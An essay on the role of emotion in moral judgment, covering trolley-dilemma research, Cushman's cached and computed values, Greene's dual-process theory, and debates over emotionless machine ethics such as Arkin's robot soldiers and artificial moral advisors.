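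One explanation is that utilitarians and egoists can ignore the same rule for different reasons. A utilitarian pushes the man off the bridge because five deaths are worse than one. An egoist may approve of pushing him because the rule against killing means little to him, and he cares no more about the five than about the one. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that ordinary people's answers also depend on things an impartial judge would ignore. They are more willing to accept a sacrifice that also benefits them, and their answers depend on whether the people involved are foreigners or compatriots.

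### What defenders of utilitarian judgment can say

A defender of utilitarianism can reply that a view can be true even if unpleasant people hold it. A doctor who doesn't care about his patients may still diagnose them correctly. If saving five people justifies killing one, a callous person who says so is right, and his motive affects only what we think of him.

This reply seems correct, but it defends only the theory, not the judgment of the people who give utilitarian answers. It also means that the theory can't draw support from the experiments. Some writers extend Greene's argument against deontological intuitions and claim that utilitarian answers deserve more trust because they come from reasoning about harms and benefits. But if many people give those answers simply because they are less averse to harming others, the answers are no evidence of better reasoning.

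Defenders can also say that two kinds of people answer yes. Some feel little aversion to harming the one, and others feel it strongly but care even more about the five. A correlation of 0.29 means that psychopathy scores account for only about 8% of the variation in answers, which leaves room for many people of the second kind. However, if they were common, yes answers should correlate with impartial concern after adjusting for antisocial tendencies. Kahane and colleagues made that adjustment and still found no correlation. Some people who would push the man may be sincere utilitarians, but the dilemmas are a poor way to identify them.

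Kahane and colleagues don't claim to have refuted utilitarianism either. They regard impartial concern for everyone's good as the core of the theory, and sacrificing one person as an unusual application of it. They think researchers are mistaken to treat willingness to push a man off a bridge as a measure of the whole outlook.

### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

People may choose badly because they don't know what is right or because they don't care enough to do it. Like EVR, other vmPFC patients fit the second description better. They rejected every selfish act in the eight easy dilemmas, and they gave unfair offers the same unfairness ratings as other players did. Failed attempts are an exception, because these patients judge them unusually leniently.

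The evidence is harder to interpret for people with psychopathic traits. In the first study by Kahane and colleagues, they were much more lenient about misconduct at work (a correlation of 0.58). They may not see padding expenses as wrong, or they may know that it counts as wrong but call it acceptable because it doesn't bother them. Asking the same people what their employer or a court would say might show which explanation is right.

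Some of the connection also comes from the questionnaire itself. One item asks people whether they agree that success is about the survival of the fittest and that the losers are no concern of theirs, which is already a moral opinion. The participants were members of the public who took an online survey, and a high score among them falls well short of a diagnosis of psychopathy. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether violent offenders with that diagnosis know right from wrong.

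### When less emotion is an advantage

The coin game suited people with blunted emotions because it required them to notice very little. They knew the odds, their choices affected nobody else, and the payoffs covered everything that mattered. A fund manager who has to stick to a sound plan after a bad week is in a similar position, and so is a driver who knows what to do on ice. Shiv and colleagues limited their conclusion to known risks, since the same patients do badly when they have to discover the risks for themselves.

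Other tasks depend on a concern that the payoffs don't include. For example, a player who can keep a trusting partner's money will earn more if he feels no guilt, and his partner will earn less. The blunted player has not miscalculated, so being calmer or cleverer would not make him treat his partner better. He would need some other reason to pay her back, such as a rule he accepts or a court that will enforce the debt.

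## When should an emotional reaction be trusted?

Suppose a nurse starts her career under a surgeon who humiliates anyone who questions him. After a few bad experiences, the thought of correcting a surgeon makes her anxious. She then moves to a hospital where surgeons thank nurses for catching mistakes, and in her first week she sees one about to operate on the wrong knee. She feels the same anxious urge to keep quiet. That anxiety was a good guide to how the old surgeon would react, but it misleads her here, and she can't tell this from how it feels.

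### Cached and computed values

In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed an account of moral judgment that fits such cases. It draws on a distinction in computer science between two ways of learning what to do. The first stores a value for each type of action, based on how that action has turned out before. A person can use this cached value without working out the consequences again. The second builds a model of what leads to what, then computes an action's value from its likely outcomes. The nurse's anxiety reflects a cached value. If she instead thinks about what this surgeon will say and what will happen to the patient, she is computing the action's value from a model.

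A simple rule describes how a cached value changes with experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the stored value, r is how well the action turned out this time, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The stored value moves part of the way towards the latest result. Suppose the nurse's stored value for speaking up is −8, but at the new hospital speaking up is worth +20 each time, and α is 0.1.

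| Times she has spoken up | Calculation | Cached value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −8 |
| 1 | −8 + 0.1 × 28 | −5.2 |
| 2 | −5.2 + 0.1 × 25.2 | −2.68 |
| 3 | −2.68 + 0.1 × 22.68 | −0.41 |
| 4 | −0.41 + 0.1 × 20.41 | 1.63 |

She has to speak up four times before her reaction turns favourable. With α at 0.5, once would be enough, but a fast learner is also easily misled. If speaking up had a well-founded value of 20, one bad outcome of −30 would lower it to −5 at the faster rate but only to 15 at the slower one.

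The table applies only if she speaks up. If her anxiety keeps her quiet, she gets no new results to learn from, and the learned value stays at −8 however long she works there. A computed value can change as soon as a colleague explains how the hospital treats such warnings, because she can then work out that she should speak. But working this out takes time, and her conclusion will be wrong if the colleague is wrong.

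Experiments with rats show the same contrast. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in eating. The rat sometimes keeps pressing when it returns to the lever, as we would expect if it had stored a value for pressing and wasn't thinking about the food. Under other conditions it stops, so rats seem able to use both kinds of value.

Cached values do depend on context, so swinging a hammer at a nail has a different value from swinging it at a shin. Cushman also cites evidence that people update these values by watching others, listening to advice and imagining what would have happened if they had acted differently. The nurse might therefore become less anxious after seeing a colleague thanked. But operating theatres look much alike, so the old value comes to her mind in the new place.

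### Evidence that people cache moral values

Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform harmless imitations of violent acts, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when people watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't imitate violence. The participants knew that nobody would get hurt, so they can't have been reacting to an expected injury. If they had been picturing an injury, watching should have affected them as much as acting did, so they seem to have been averse to the act itself.

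This aversion may also affect how people judge others. In another set of studies, people rated how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife during a play, or if they saw a football player break his leg. Those who found harmless acts like the stabbing more upsetting were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. How upset they said they would be at seeing injuries predicted their moral judgments weakly or not at all. These are correlations, but they are hard to explain if people condemn a sacrifice only because they care about the victim.

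Cushman uses the idea to explain why most people would turn a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but few would push someone in front of it. Children who push others usually make them cry and get scolded, so most of us learned early to dislike pushing. We didn't learn to dislike flipping switches, because that rarely ends badly. He predicts that people will think it worse to push a man with their hands than with their buttocks, even if the contact and force are the same, because people usually push with their hands. He left this prediction for others to test.

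Cushman acknowledges that the account has limits. For example, the aversion to incest between siblings seems to be partly innate, and people also follow explicit rules they have been taught. But the account corrects a common way of separating emotion from reason. Emotion contributes to computed values too, because knowing that five is more than one won't make anyone save the five unless she also cares about their lives. A person can test whether a reaction is cached by asking whether it would change if the consequences did. The nurse's anxiety would remain, while her concern for the patient would disappear if the surgeon moved to the correct knee.

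### Greene's dual-process theory

Joshua Greene does divide moral judgment into an emotional system and a reasoning system. He compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. On the science website Edge, he explains that the automatic settings are efficient and usually work well, while the manual mode is slow and easy to misuse but can handle new kinds of problems. In his dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses typically produce deontological judgments, such as refusing to push the man, and conscious reasoning typically produces consequentialist ones.

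Several kinds of evidence support the theory. Brain scans showed different patterns of activity when people made the two kinds of judgment. In one experiment, giving people a second mental task slowed their utilitarian answers to dilemmas like the pushing case, but not to those like the switch case. In another, a second task made deontological answers more common. The utilitarian answers of patients with vmPFC damage also fit the theory.

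The brain scans are weaker evidence than they seem. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) reviews the six brain regions that Greene assigned to the emotional system and finds that only one, the posterior cingulate cortex, is associated solely with emotion. But Greene's team had also found that region active during consequentialist judgments. They suggested that it might supply the motivation to act on a judgment, but admitted they had no evidence for this. If Cushman is right that people must care about the five, something has to supply that motivation, so the finding may damage a strict division between emotion and reason more than it damages his account.

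Reasoning does not always favour good consequences, either. Immanuel Kant, the best-known deontologist, held that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding. Kant reached this view by reasoning from a principle, whereas most people's gut reaction is to lie and save the victim. Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, report that many cognitive scientists have rejected Greene's theory on empirical grounds. It seems safer to say that judgments vary in how quick and automatic they are than to identify each system with a moral theory.

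### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, uses the theory to argue for certain forms of consequentialism. The part of his argument about when to trust automatic reactions could be right even if he has misdescribed the two systems. He thinks such reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them. That experience may be our ancestors', as with an inborn readiness to fear snakes; our culture's, as when someone who has never been shot at fears guns; or our own, as when a child touches a hot stove. Without any of these, Greene says, it would take "a cognitive miracle" for our instincts about a problem to be reliably good. He therefore recommends relying more on conscious reasoning for unfamiliar problems, which he suspects include climate change, global poverty and runaway trolleys.

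Dale thinks the idea of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to use. One of Greene's examples is learning to drive, but a learner can already judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. People have always had to deal with disease, yet every decision about a sick person involves something new, such as her medical history or what she can afford. If every problem mixes old and new, Greene needs to say how much novelty makes a problem unfamiliar, and Dale sees no convincing place to draw the line. The answer would also vary from person to person, and people may be poor judges of how well their own experience has prepared them.

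The test still seems usable without an exact line. Nobody can say exactly when a driver becomes too tired to drive, but someone who has been awake for 24 hours should still stop. A more serious objection is that Greene's definition makes the test circular. He calls a problem unfamiliar when our experience of it is inadequate, and experience is adequate if it has given us reliable reactions. We would then have to know whether our reactions were reliable before we could tell whether the problem was familiar, but the test was supposed to use familiarity to tell us whether they were reliable.

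Greene does offer an independent sign, which is disagreement. If two people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, at least one of them probably has a misleading intuition. Unless they can tell whose it is, both should be less confident. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too. They do, but that matters only if disagreement is supposed to detect novelty. Disagreement works as a direct sign that somebody's reaction is wrong whether the problem is old or new. Agreement is much less informative, because people can share a mistaken reaction, as the adults around Huckleberry Finn largely did about slavery.

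Dale also imagines the daughter of two climate scientists, who has thought about climate change all her life, to show that a problem can be familiar to one person and strange to her neighbour. The example may also show that someone can become very familiar with a problem without learning anything from the results of her choices. The daughter may have strong feelings about what we owe to people in the next century, but nothing has happened to her that would have corrected them if they were wrong.

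### Practice and feedback

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied how firefighters and other experts use intuition well. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that certain cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Feeling confident is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

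Asking whether someone has had feedback on their reactions is more useful than asking whether a problem is familiar, because other people can often check the answer. A hospice nurse who senses that a patient is frightened can ask him, and over the years she will have asked hundreds. A magistrate who refuses bail because a defendant alarms him never finds out how the defendant would have behaved if released. After 20 years the magistrate may feel as sure as the nurse does, but he has had feedback on only some of his decisions.

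In moral matters, people usually get feedback about whether others approve, rather than whether they did right. The nurse at the first hospital had a regular environment and prompt feedback. Her anxiety accurately predicted the surgeon's anger, but it also led her to let mistakes pass. A boy in a slave-owning town would also soon learn which acts brought praise and which brought punishment. If his feelings came to match his neighbours' reactions perfectly, he would have met both conditions and learned to despise people who helped slaves escape. We can use Kahneman and Klein's conditions to judge whether someone's intuition will be accurate about the thing she gets feedback on, but we still have to decide whether that is the thing that matters.

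In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman grants for the sake of argument that utilitarian reasoning is the best way to find the correct moral standard, but argues that the research still supports using intuition to decide how to behave in our own lives. Greene gives much the same advice about ordinary situations, and said in a talk, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), that good moral judgment needs both the automatic settings and the manual mode. Cushman's account helps explain why a utilitarian might agree. A person's reluctance to lie reflects how many past lies turned out, so she may do better by consulting it than by trying to predict the effects of each lie, especially when the lie would suit her.

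### Fit with the environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer puts less weight on experience and asks whether a shortcut suits the environment where someone uses it. *No Need to Get Emotional?* cites work by him and his colleagues in which simple heuristics sometimes did significantly better than judgments that tried to take everything into account. One reason is that a thorough calculation needs many estimates, and if most of them are guesses, adding them up can be worse than relying on a single good cue.

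This creates a difficulty for Greene. On an unfamiliar problem, people have untrained reactions, but they also know little about the consequences of their choices. Suppose doctors facing a new disease want to give patients an untested drug without asking them. Greene is right that the doctors' unease, which comes from older cases, may not suit the new disease. But if they discount it and calculate, as his test recommends, they have to guess how well the drug works, how many patients it would harm, and how many people would avoid hospitals if the story came out. Following a rule against experimenting on people without their consent requires none of these estimates.

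Szigeti predicts that guilt works best for a single visible act with a nearby victim, which is also a claim about fit. On this view, a reaction can be unreliable even in a familiar setting. For example, most people who drive in a polluted city have done so for years and feel no guiltier than when they started.

But to measure fit, we need to know the right answers in enough cases to see how often the shortcut gives them. Gigerenzer can check a guess about the size of a city against a census, but we can check guilt only against considered moral judgments. Those judgments are good enough when nearly everyone agrees, as they do about forgotten promises and closed roads, but they help much less with the disputed cases in which people most want to know whether to trust their feelings.

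### Emotions as a learning system

The philosopher Peter Railton argued in 2014 for a more favourable view of emotion. As Greene (2017) presents the argument, research on learning suggests that people may acquire intuitions through sophisticated mechanisms that respond to many kinds of information at once. If so, emotions are not fixed settings, and a person with wide experience may have good reason to trust a feeling she can't explain. An experienced teacher who feels that something is wrong with a pupil may be combining dozens of small changes in his behaviour that she wouldn't have thought worth mentioning individually.

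Some of Cushman's evidence supports Railton. If advice, observation and imagination change people's stored values, a person's feelings can improve without her first making the mistake herself. Emotions can also respond to predicted outcomes. Someone who vividly imagines the patient waking up with a scar on the wrong knee may feel a dread that outweighs her anxiety about the surgeon. In that case her emotion reflects the computed value, and it would be odd to tell her to set it aside because it is a feeling.

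Greene questions how far this optimism should go. He thinks intuitions handle conflicts between "Me" and "Us" fairly well, because people have long needed to restrain their selfishness to cooperate within a group. He trusts them much less in conflicts between "Us" and "Them", because people mostly evolved to favour their own side. Dale objects that cultures also shape intuitions, and that most cultures now have plenty of experience with outsiders and global problems.

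But experience can also make people's reactions to outsiders worse. A child who hears only frightening stories about the people across the border will grow more afraid with each one, and a more sensitive learner would become afraid sooner. She may also avoid meeting anyone who would change her mind, much as the nurse avoids speaking up. Railton may well be right that emotional learning is flexible, but whether to trust a particular emotion would still depend on the experience that shaped it. His argument therefore strengthens the case for examining people's experience instead of dismissing all their feelings.

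### Berker's objection

The philosopher Selim Berker argues in *The normative insignificance of neuroscience* (2009) that neuroscience adds no support to arguments like Greene's, because they depend on intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. For example, someone might argue that people object to pushing the man because it involves "personal force", meaning roughly that one person's muscles directly move another, and that we should ignore the objection because personal force is morally irrelevant. The claim that personal force is irrelevant is a moral judgment, and anyone who accepts it already has a reason to ignore personal force, whichever part of the brain responds to it.

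Greene can answer that people don't know what their judgments respond to until someone runs an experiment. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that when people notice the influence of physical force on their judgments, they often reject it as irrelevant. One participant wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling", because it had seemed more passive. People like this one could reject the influence without a new moral principle once they learned this fact about themselves. In ordinary reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgments of cases until the two fit together. Greene (2016) wants them to include what science has found out about their own minds, a method he calls "double-wide reflective equilibrium".

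Berker seems right that no experiment can show that force is irrelevant, but Greene also seems right that an experiment may be needed to show that force is what moved us. The useful experiment changes the amount of force, leaves the rest of the story alone, and requires only a questionnaire. Brain scans add little, because even if people's response to force turned out to come from a region devoted to calculation, participants who thought force was irrelevant would have just as much reason to discount that response.

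Even if everyone agreed to ignore force, there would still be a case against pushing. Pushing the man off the bridge uses him as a means of stopping the trolley, while the man on the side track dies as a side effect of turning it. Cushman reports that this difference accounts for about half of the gap between people's judgments of the two cases, and many philosophers defend it as morally important. Cushman suggests that people's sensitivity to it could also come from a cached value, because plans that include harming someone usually turn out badly. That might explain why people feel the difference, but not whether they are right to feel it.

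Greene's argument from unfamiliar problems avoids Berker's objection only in part. The argument doesn't involve force, but to say that someone's experience has been inadequate for a moral problem, we need some idea of what a good reaction to the problem would be, and that is again a moral judgment.

### Emotions as the final authority

If we need moral judgments to check emotions, where do those judgments come from? Sentimentalists believe that values depend in some way on human feelings. *No Need to Get Emotional?* divides their view of moral knowledge into three claims. The first is that a feeling gives us some reason to accept what it suggests. The second is that this reason can be defeated, for instance if something is interfering with our normal sensibilities. The third is that if people still disagree about whether an act was courageous or wrong, the final appeal is to how they feel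 about it. Szigeti accepts the first two claims but rejects the third, because emotions used as shortcuts give only approximate answers, and reflection has to be able to correct them.

His main evidence is that feelings become confused in difficult cases. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a woman must choose one of her two children to be killed, or both will die. Whatever she does, she will feel something like guilt, along with terrible doubt. Philosophers who have discussed the case sometimes call the feeling guilt and sometimes regret, but only guilt would suggest that she did wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own has a similarly unclear feeling. Neither of them can determine whether they did wrong by consulting a feeling they can't identify.

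A sentimentalist might reply that only the feelings of normal people in normal circumstances settle moral questions. Szigeti answers that Sophie's feelings are normal, and so are the drivers who feel no guilt over pollution. Even in good light, normal people see a straight stick as bent when it is half in water. He adds that utilitarianism clearly isn't shown to be false by the fact that callous people tend to give more utilitarian answers.

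The example of the stick can also help the sentimentalist. We know the stick is straight because we can correct one perception with others, by pulling it out of the water and looking again or by running a finger along it. A driver who feels no guilt may correct his feelings in the same way. He might meet a child with asthma and pity her, then notice how angry he would be at a factory that did the same harm, and come to think he has done wrong. He has reasoned his way to this conclusion, but he started from feelings. Szigeti shows that no single feeling is decisive. It is harder to show that we could correct our feelings without relying on other feelings.

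Szigeti's model also assumes that what a feeling helps us detect exists independently of the feeling. This is easy to accept for danger, which exists whether or not anybody is afraid. It is doubtful for humor, because there may be nothing more to a joke's being funny than that it amuses a suitable audience. Sentimentalists think moral value is more like humor than Szigeti allows. The heuristics model can't refute them, because it starts by assuming that value is independent of feeling. The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem to, because both sides agree that people should sometimes overrule a strong feeling, and both need a way to tell when.

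### Deciding when to deliberate

Arbitration is the process that determines whether a quick reaction or slower deliberation controls a choice. It has to rely on signals that are quicker to get than a fully reasoned answer, because thinking the whole matter through to check the reaction would use up the time the reaction was meant to save.

A rough calculation shows what those signals need to estimate. Deliberation is worth its cost if

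p × c × L > D

where p is the chance that the reaction is wrong, c is the chance that deliberation would correct it, L is the harm the mistake would do, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a social worker is alarmed by what she sees on a visit and wants to take a child into care that night. Say p is 0.2, c is 0.5 and L is 100, so that deliberation saves 10 on average. If an hour of phone calls would cost 3, she should make them. If the child may be attacked within the hour and D is 40, she should act. The numbers are invented and she could never know them exactly, but novelty and conflict can tell her something about p, the stakes about L, and the time available about D.

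Novelty suggests that an emotional reaction may be out of date, and Wallach and his colleagues' LIDA model also uses it to prompt deliberation. This cue fails when a new situation looks like an old one, as the new operating theatre did to the nurse. It can also prompt deliberation when the old reaction is still reliable. A fraud that uses a new payment app may seem to call for fresh thought, but the victim's ordinary suspicion of strangers who ask for money would have protected her.

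A machine that learns from human judgments has a similar difficulty. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues consider an outbreak of a new disease that leaves too few beds and ventilators. Past human decisions will include no close match, so copying them won't be enough, and the system may also need principles to reason from. One principle they describe is to count how many people would want to do the same thing, estimate what would happen if they all did it, and turn the result into a judgment of how acceptable the action is. This could account for the harm a single driver does to a city's air, which people tend not to feel guilty about. But the system would still need to recognise that the case was of a new kind.

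Conflict between an emotional reaction and a principle is a sign that something is wrong with one of them. Awad and colleagues base their whole approach on this idea, arguing that designers should revise either the intuition about a case or the principle until the two agree. But no conflict appears when a mistaken reaction and a mistaken principle agree, as they did for most people in Huck's town. Conflict can also persist after the question is settled. For example, a nervous passenger who has read the accident statistics may still be afraid when the plane shakes, but gains nothing by reading them again.

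High stakes are a reason to take more care, but people often judge the stakes by their feelings. *No Need to Get Emotional?* cites research in which people thought cancer hazards were riskier than accident hazards, and wanted more regulation of them, because they dreaded cancer. A person who deliberates only when something feels important will give little thought to risks she doesn't dread. She may also overlook small decisions that add up. Each delay in answering a lonely relative's letters seems trivial, but together the delays may amount to neglect.

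Shortage of time is the best reason to act without thinking. In one of Dale's examples, a bystander who sees a child drowning has to jump in at once. But if the water is so rough that they would both die, she has only a moment to notice the danger and needs to stop herself. People also misjudge how little time they have. Fear makes a situation feel urgent whether or not it is, and a swindler who says the offer ends tonight is trying to create that feeling. It often helps to ask whether a short delay would do any harm.

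None of these signals estimates c, the chance that deliberation would help. A furious person may have a whole afternoon to think and spend it looking for more reasons to be angry. Cushman suggests that people often condemn an act because of a cached value, then search for harmful consequences that would justify the verdict. The formula also leaves out the possibility that deliberation will replace a good reaction with a bad one. When Huckleberry Finn hesitated to turn in his friend Jim, the situation was unfamiliar, his feelings conflicted with his principles, and Jim's freedom was at stake. Every signal except lack of time favored deliberation, but if he had acted on the conclusion his principles supported, he would have sent Jim back to slavery.

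## Would a machine without emotions make better moral decisions?

The simplest argument for moral machines without emotions is that they would lack many of the motives and moods that lead people to do wrong. The nurse who saw a surgeon about to operate on the wrong knee wanted to keep quiet because another surgeon had taught her to be afraid. A computer that compared the surgeon's position with the patient's scan would not be afraid, and it would sound the alarm as readily at the end of a night shift as at the start.

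### The case for leaving emotion out

Designers can build a machine that never acts out of greed, lust or revenge, as DeBaets (2014) points out in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* If a program with no desire for money awards a city's building contracts, a builder can't bribe it, though he could still bribe the programmer. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes the computer scientist James Gips, who wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but that a robot could.

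A machine can also consider more options. The teacher who saw pupils laughing at a boy faced nearly 1.9 million possible sequences over five steps. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would check them all in about two seconds. But eight steps would take it three hours, and ten steps 41 days. Searching also can't supply missing facts, so the advantage is largest where the options are few and the facts are already on record.

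A machine without emotions could also be more consistent. Suppose two men apply for the last bed in a hostel, and the manager chooses the one who makes her laugh. A program that considers only need would rank them in the same order however funny they were.

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited *Machine Ethics* (2011), want to create machines that act ethically on their own. They argue that machines will clearly be capable of harming people, and that machine ethics is a more realistic answer to public fears than preventing robots from being developed. This argument requires only that machines be safer with ethical principles than without them, not that they be better than people. With a colleague, the Andersons also built a program to train and assist people who must obtain patients' informed consent. Wallach thought it promising but wasn't sure it would handle complicated cases.

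### Soldiers and robots

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He compares robots with frightened, angry and exhausted soldiers, and cites the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq to show how badly some soldiers behave. A robot that doesn't need to protect itself can wait until it has confirmed its target.

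Arkin also thinks robots could avoid a mistake he calls scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. This mistake may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot could combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and it could report crimes by the soldiers beside it, which many soldiers say they wouldn't do.

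But anger and fear cause only some of the crimes that worry Arkin. His list of explanations also includes poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count. Armies also kill civilians deliberately, to force a population to obey or to gain a military advantage. Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build it into a weapon. His reply addresses the robot's motives, but not those of a commander who calmly decides to punish a village and could send robots to do it.

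Arkin also describes soldiers who feel too little. Long-range weapons let people kill without seeing the dead, and he worries that this "numbed killing" makes atrocities more likely. A robot feels nothing at any range, so its programmed limits would have to provide all the restraint that regret and horror sometimes provide in people. Arkin was comparing real soldiers with a robot that he hoped someone would build, and he admitted that it was too early to say whether his project would succeed. Engineers still had to turn the laws of war into rules that a machine could apply, and to make it reliably tell fighters from civilians.

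Humanitarian organisations mostly want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban those that target people, and in May 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated his call for binding rules by 2026. Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported further talks, but Russia has voted against such talks, and the United States has preferred voluntary standards to a treaty.

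### An artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose a machine that would only give advice. A user tells it what she cares about, and it gathers the facts and ranks her options. If she cares about animals, for example, it could tell her which eggs to buy, since she can't work that out just by looking at the shelf. If she has no explicit principles, it could ask her about a range of cases and derive some from her answers.

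The idea comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who analysed moral statements in terms of how an "ideal observer" would react. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It has no personal stake and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise like an ordinary person. No human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, their advisor works from the user's values, so two users could get different advice about the same eggs.

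The proposed advisor is meant to keep what emotions are good for by doing the calculations they stand in for and pointing out the morally relevant facts itself. A sudden, unfamiliar outbreak alarms people more than a familiar disease that kills steadily. In the 1990s, for example, outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria didn't, although they caused more illness and death. An advisor could compare diseases by how deadly they are and how far they are likely to spread, then look for the response that interferes least with people's liberty.

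Giubilini and Savulescu concede that emotions have two further functions. If approving of an act is an emotional attitude, the advisor can't approve of it on its user's behalf. It also can't make her want to follow its advice, though they suggest that it could monitor her body and warn her when she was in no state to decide. A study of married couples linked low blood sugar with aggression, so the advisor might suggest that she eat before continuing an argument.

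Sometimes the advice will seem wrong to her. Suppose she asks for utilitarian advice and the advisor recommends giving half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Giubilini and Savulescu welcome such conflicts because they make her compare her principles with her judgments about cases. But her emotions probably influence those judgments, so they help determine whether she accepts the advice. The proposal is for a dispassionate machine working with a person who has feelings, and its success wouldn't show that the machine could make good moral decisions without her.

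Giubilini and Savulescu also claim that people cannot know when their intuitions and emotions are trustworthy. That is too pessimistic about people who get good feedback, such as the hospice nurse. The advisor seems more useful to someone like the magistrate who refuses bail.

### Advising and acting

When a machine only advises, a person can still notice what it has missed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and uses the caller's breathing and speech to estimate whether someone is at risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on Corti, but the operator still decides what to do.

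A program meant only to advise can gradually end up making the decisions. Wallach points out that a doctor who overrules a program leaves an electronic record that a lawyer could find if the patient dies. She may start to follow the advice even when she doubts it, and after a few years the hospital's staff may no longer remember how to decide without it.

Time pressure has a similar effect. Arkin argues for using robots partly because they can process information faster than people before firing. Most of that advantage disappears if a person has to check each decision, and if she has only two seconds to do so, she will probably approve whatever appears on the screen. A machine adviser is therefore safest when the decision can wait, as with a charitable donation or a treatment plan.

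### Can a machine tell what is relevant?

Critics of unemotional machines expect them to have trouble reaching decisions, as Damasio's patient EVR did when choosing a restaurant. Without the teacher's unease, a machine might give as much attention to the colour of the pupils' bags as to their laughter.

Designers can answer that relevance doesn't have to come from a feeling. In a narrow task they can list what matters, as when a program checks prescriptions against a patient's allergies. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor gets its criterion from the user. Someone who cares about animals, for example, will want to know how the hens live. A system can also learn what is relevant from examples. Language models have made this reply more convincing, because training on written text teaches them which details people usually treat as important, without anyone listing them.

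DeBaets thinks moral agents need empathy to recognise that someone else has needs at all. In her example, a robot that answers cries for help has to distinguish a toddler from a magazine rack. But she says a designer could build this empathy from sensors that measure posture, tone of voice and signs of stress, and a simple model of what others think and want. If that is enough, the robot needs information about feelings but doesn't have to feel anything itself.

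The remaining difficulty is noticing moral problems that nobody asked about. A machine told to protect animals will check the hens but may ignore the people who pack the eggs. Someone who visited the farm might see a worker's bandaged hand and start to worry about the machinery. People often miss such problems too, so this is a reason to test how much a machine overlooks rather than assume that only emotion could find them.

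### Mercy and cruel orders

A machine with Huckleberry Finn's principles but not his sympathy would have turned Jim in. The same worry applies to war, where compassion sometimes leads soldiers to spare people or refuse an order.

Some of Arkin's own evidence supports this objection. He cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have disputed these figures, which Arkin takes to show a lack of fighting spirit. But if some of those men held back because they couldn't bring themselves to kill, their reluctance saved lives. A robot wouldn't hold back unless someone had programmed it to.

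Defenders of armed robots reply that a designer can forbid a robot to fire on anyone who has surrendered, and that the limit will still apply after the enemy has killed half the unit. Pity is less dependable, especially towards an enemy. When designers can foresee a cruelty, a fixed limit seems better than relying on a soldier's mercy.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins show what can go wrong when a machine can't recognise an exception. A woman has been drinking at home when her partner becomes violent. She runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. A friend holding the keys would understand at once why this case was different. The designers could add an exception for emergencies, but the car would then have to recognise one, and a drunk driver could pretend to be in danger. Giubilini and Savulescu accept a similar limitation in their proposed artificial moral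 advisor. They would stop it from recommending killing or stealing, and they admit that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where one of these is right, such as stealing to save someone from starvation.

A machine's moral limits also depend on who can change them. A general who wants a massacre needs many soldiers to take part, and some may refuse or tell a journalist. If his army consists of robots, he may need only the few people who can change their software. Locks and outside inspectors would make this harder, but they would have to replace the protection that many separate people's consciences now provide, however unreliable each person is.

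### Judgment and responsibility

Some philosophers think emotions are a necessary part of moral judgment. On their view, a program that classifies torture as wrong is only sorting cases, because it doesn't care about the victim. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has called the word "moral" a Trojan horse, since it brings in human ideas that have no place in a computer system.

DeBaets answers that a machine's decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them, and that philosophers can set the question of consciousness aside. For many purposes this seems right. A pump that stops before giving a fatal dose protects the patient whether or not it cares about her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would agree that the pump is useful, but they would call it safe instead of moral. They observe that nobody thinks a blade guard makes a lawnmower a moral agent.

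Even if a machine usually behaves well, someone has to answer for its mistakes. Suppose a man dies after a program gives the last intensive-care bed to another patient, and his family wants to know why. The program can give its reasons, but it can't feel sorry, and switching it off wouldn't punish anyone. Wallach expects that, for some time, responsibility will stay with the people who develop, sell and operate such machines. He also warns that it may be hard to find who is at fault when so many people contribute to a complex system. Investigators needed a great deal of time and money to trace the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to small rubber seals. A hospital can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who will answer for the program.

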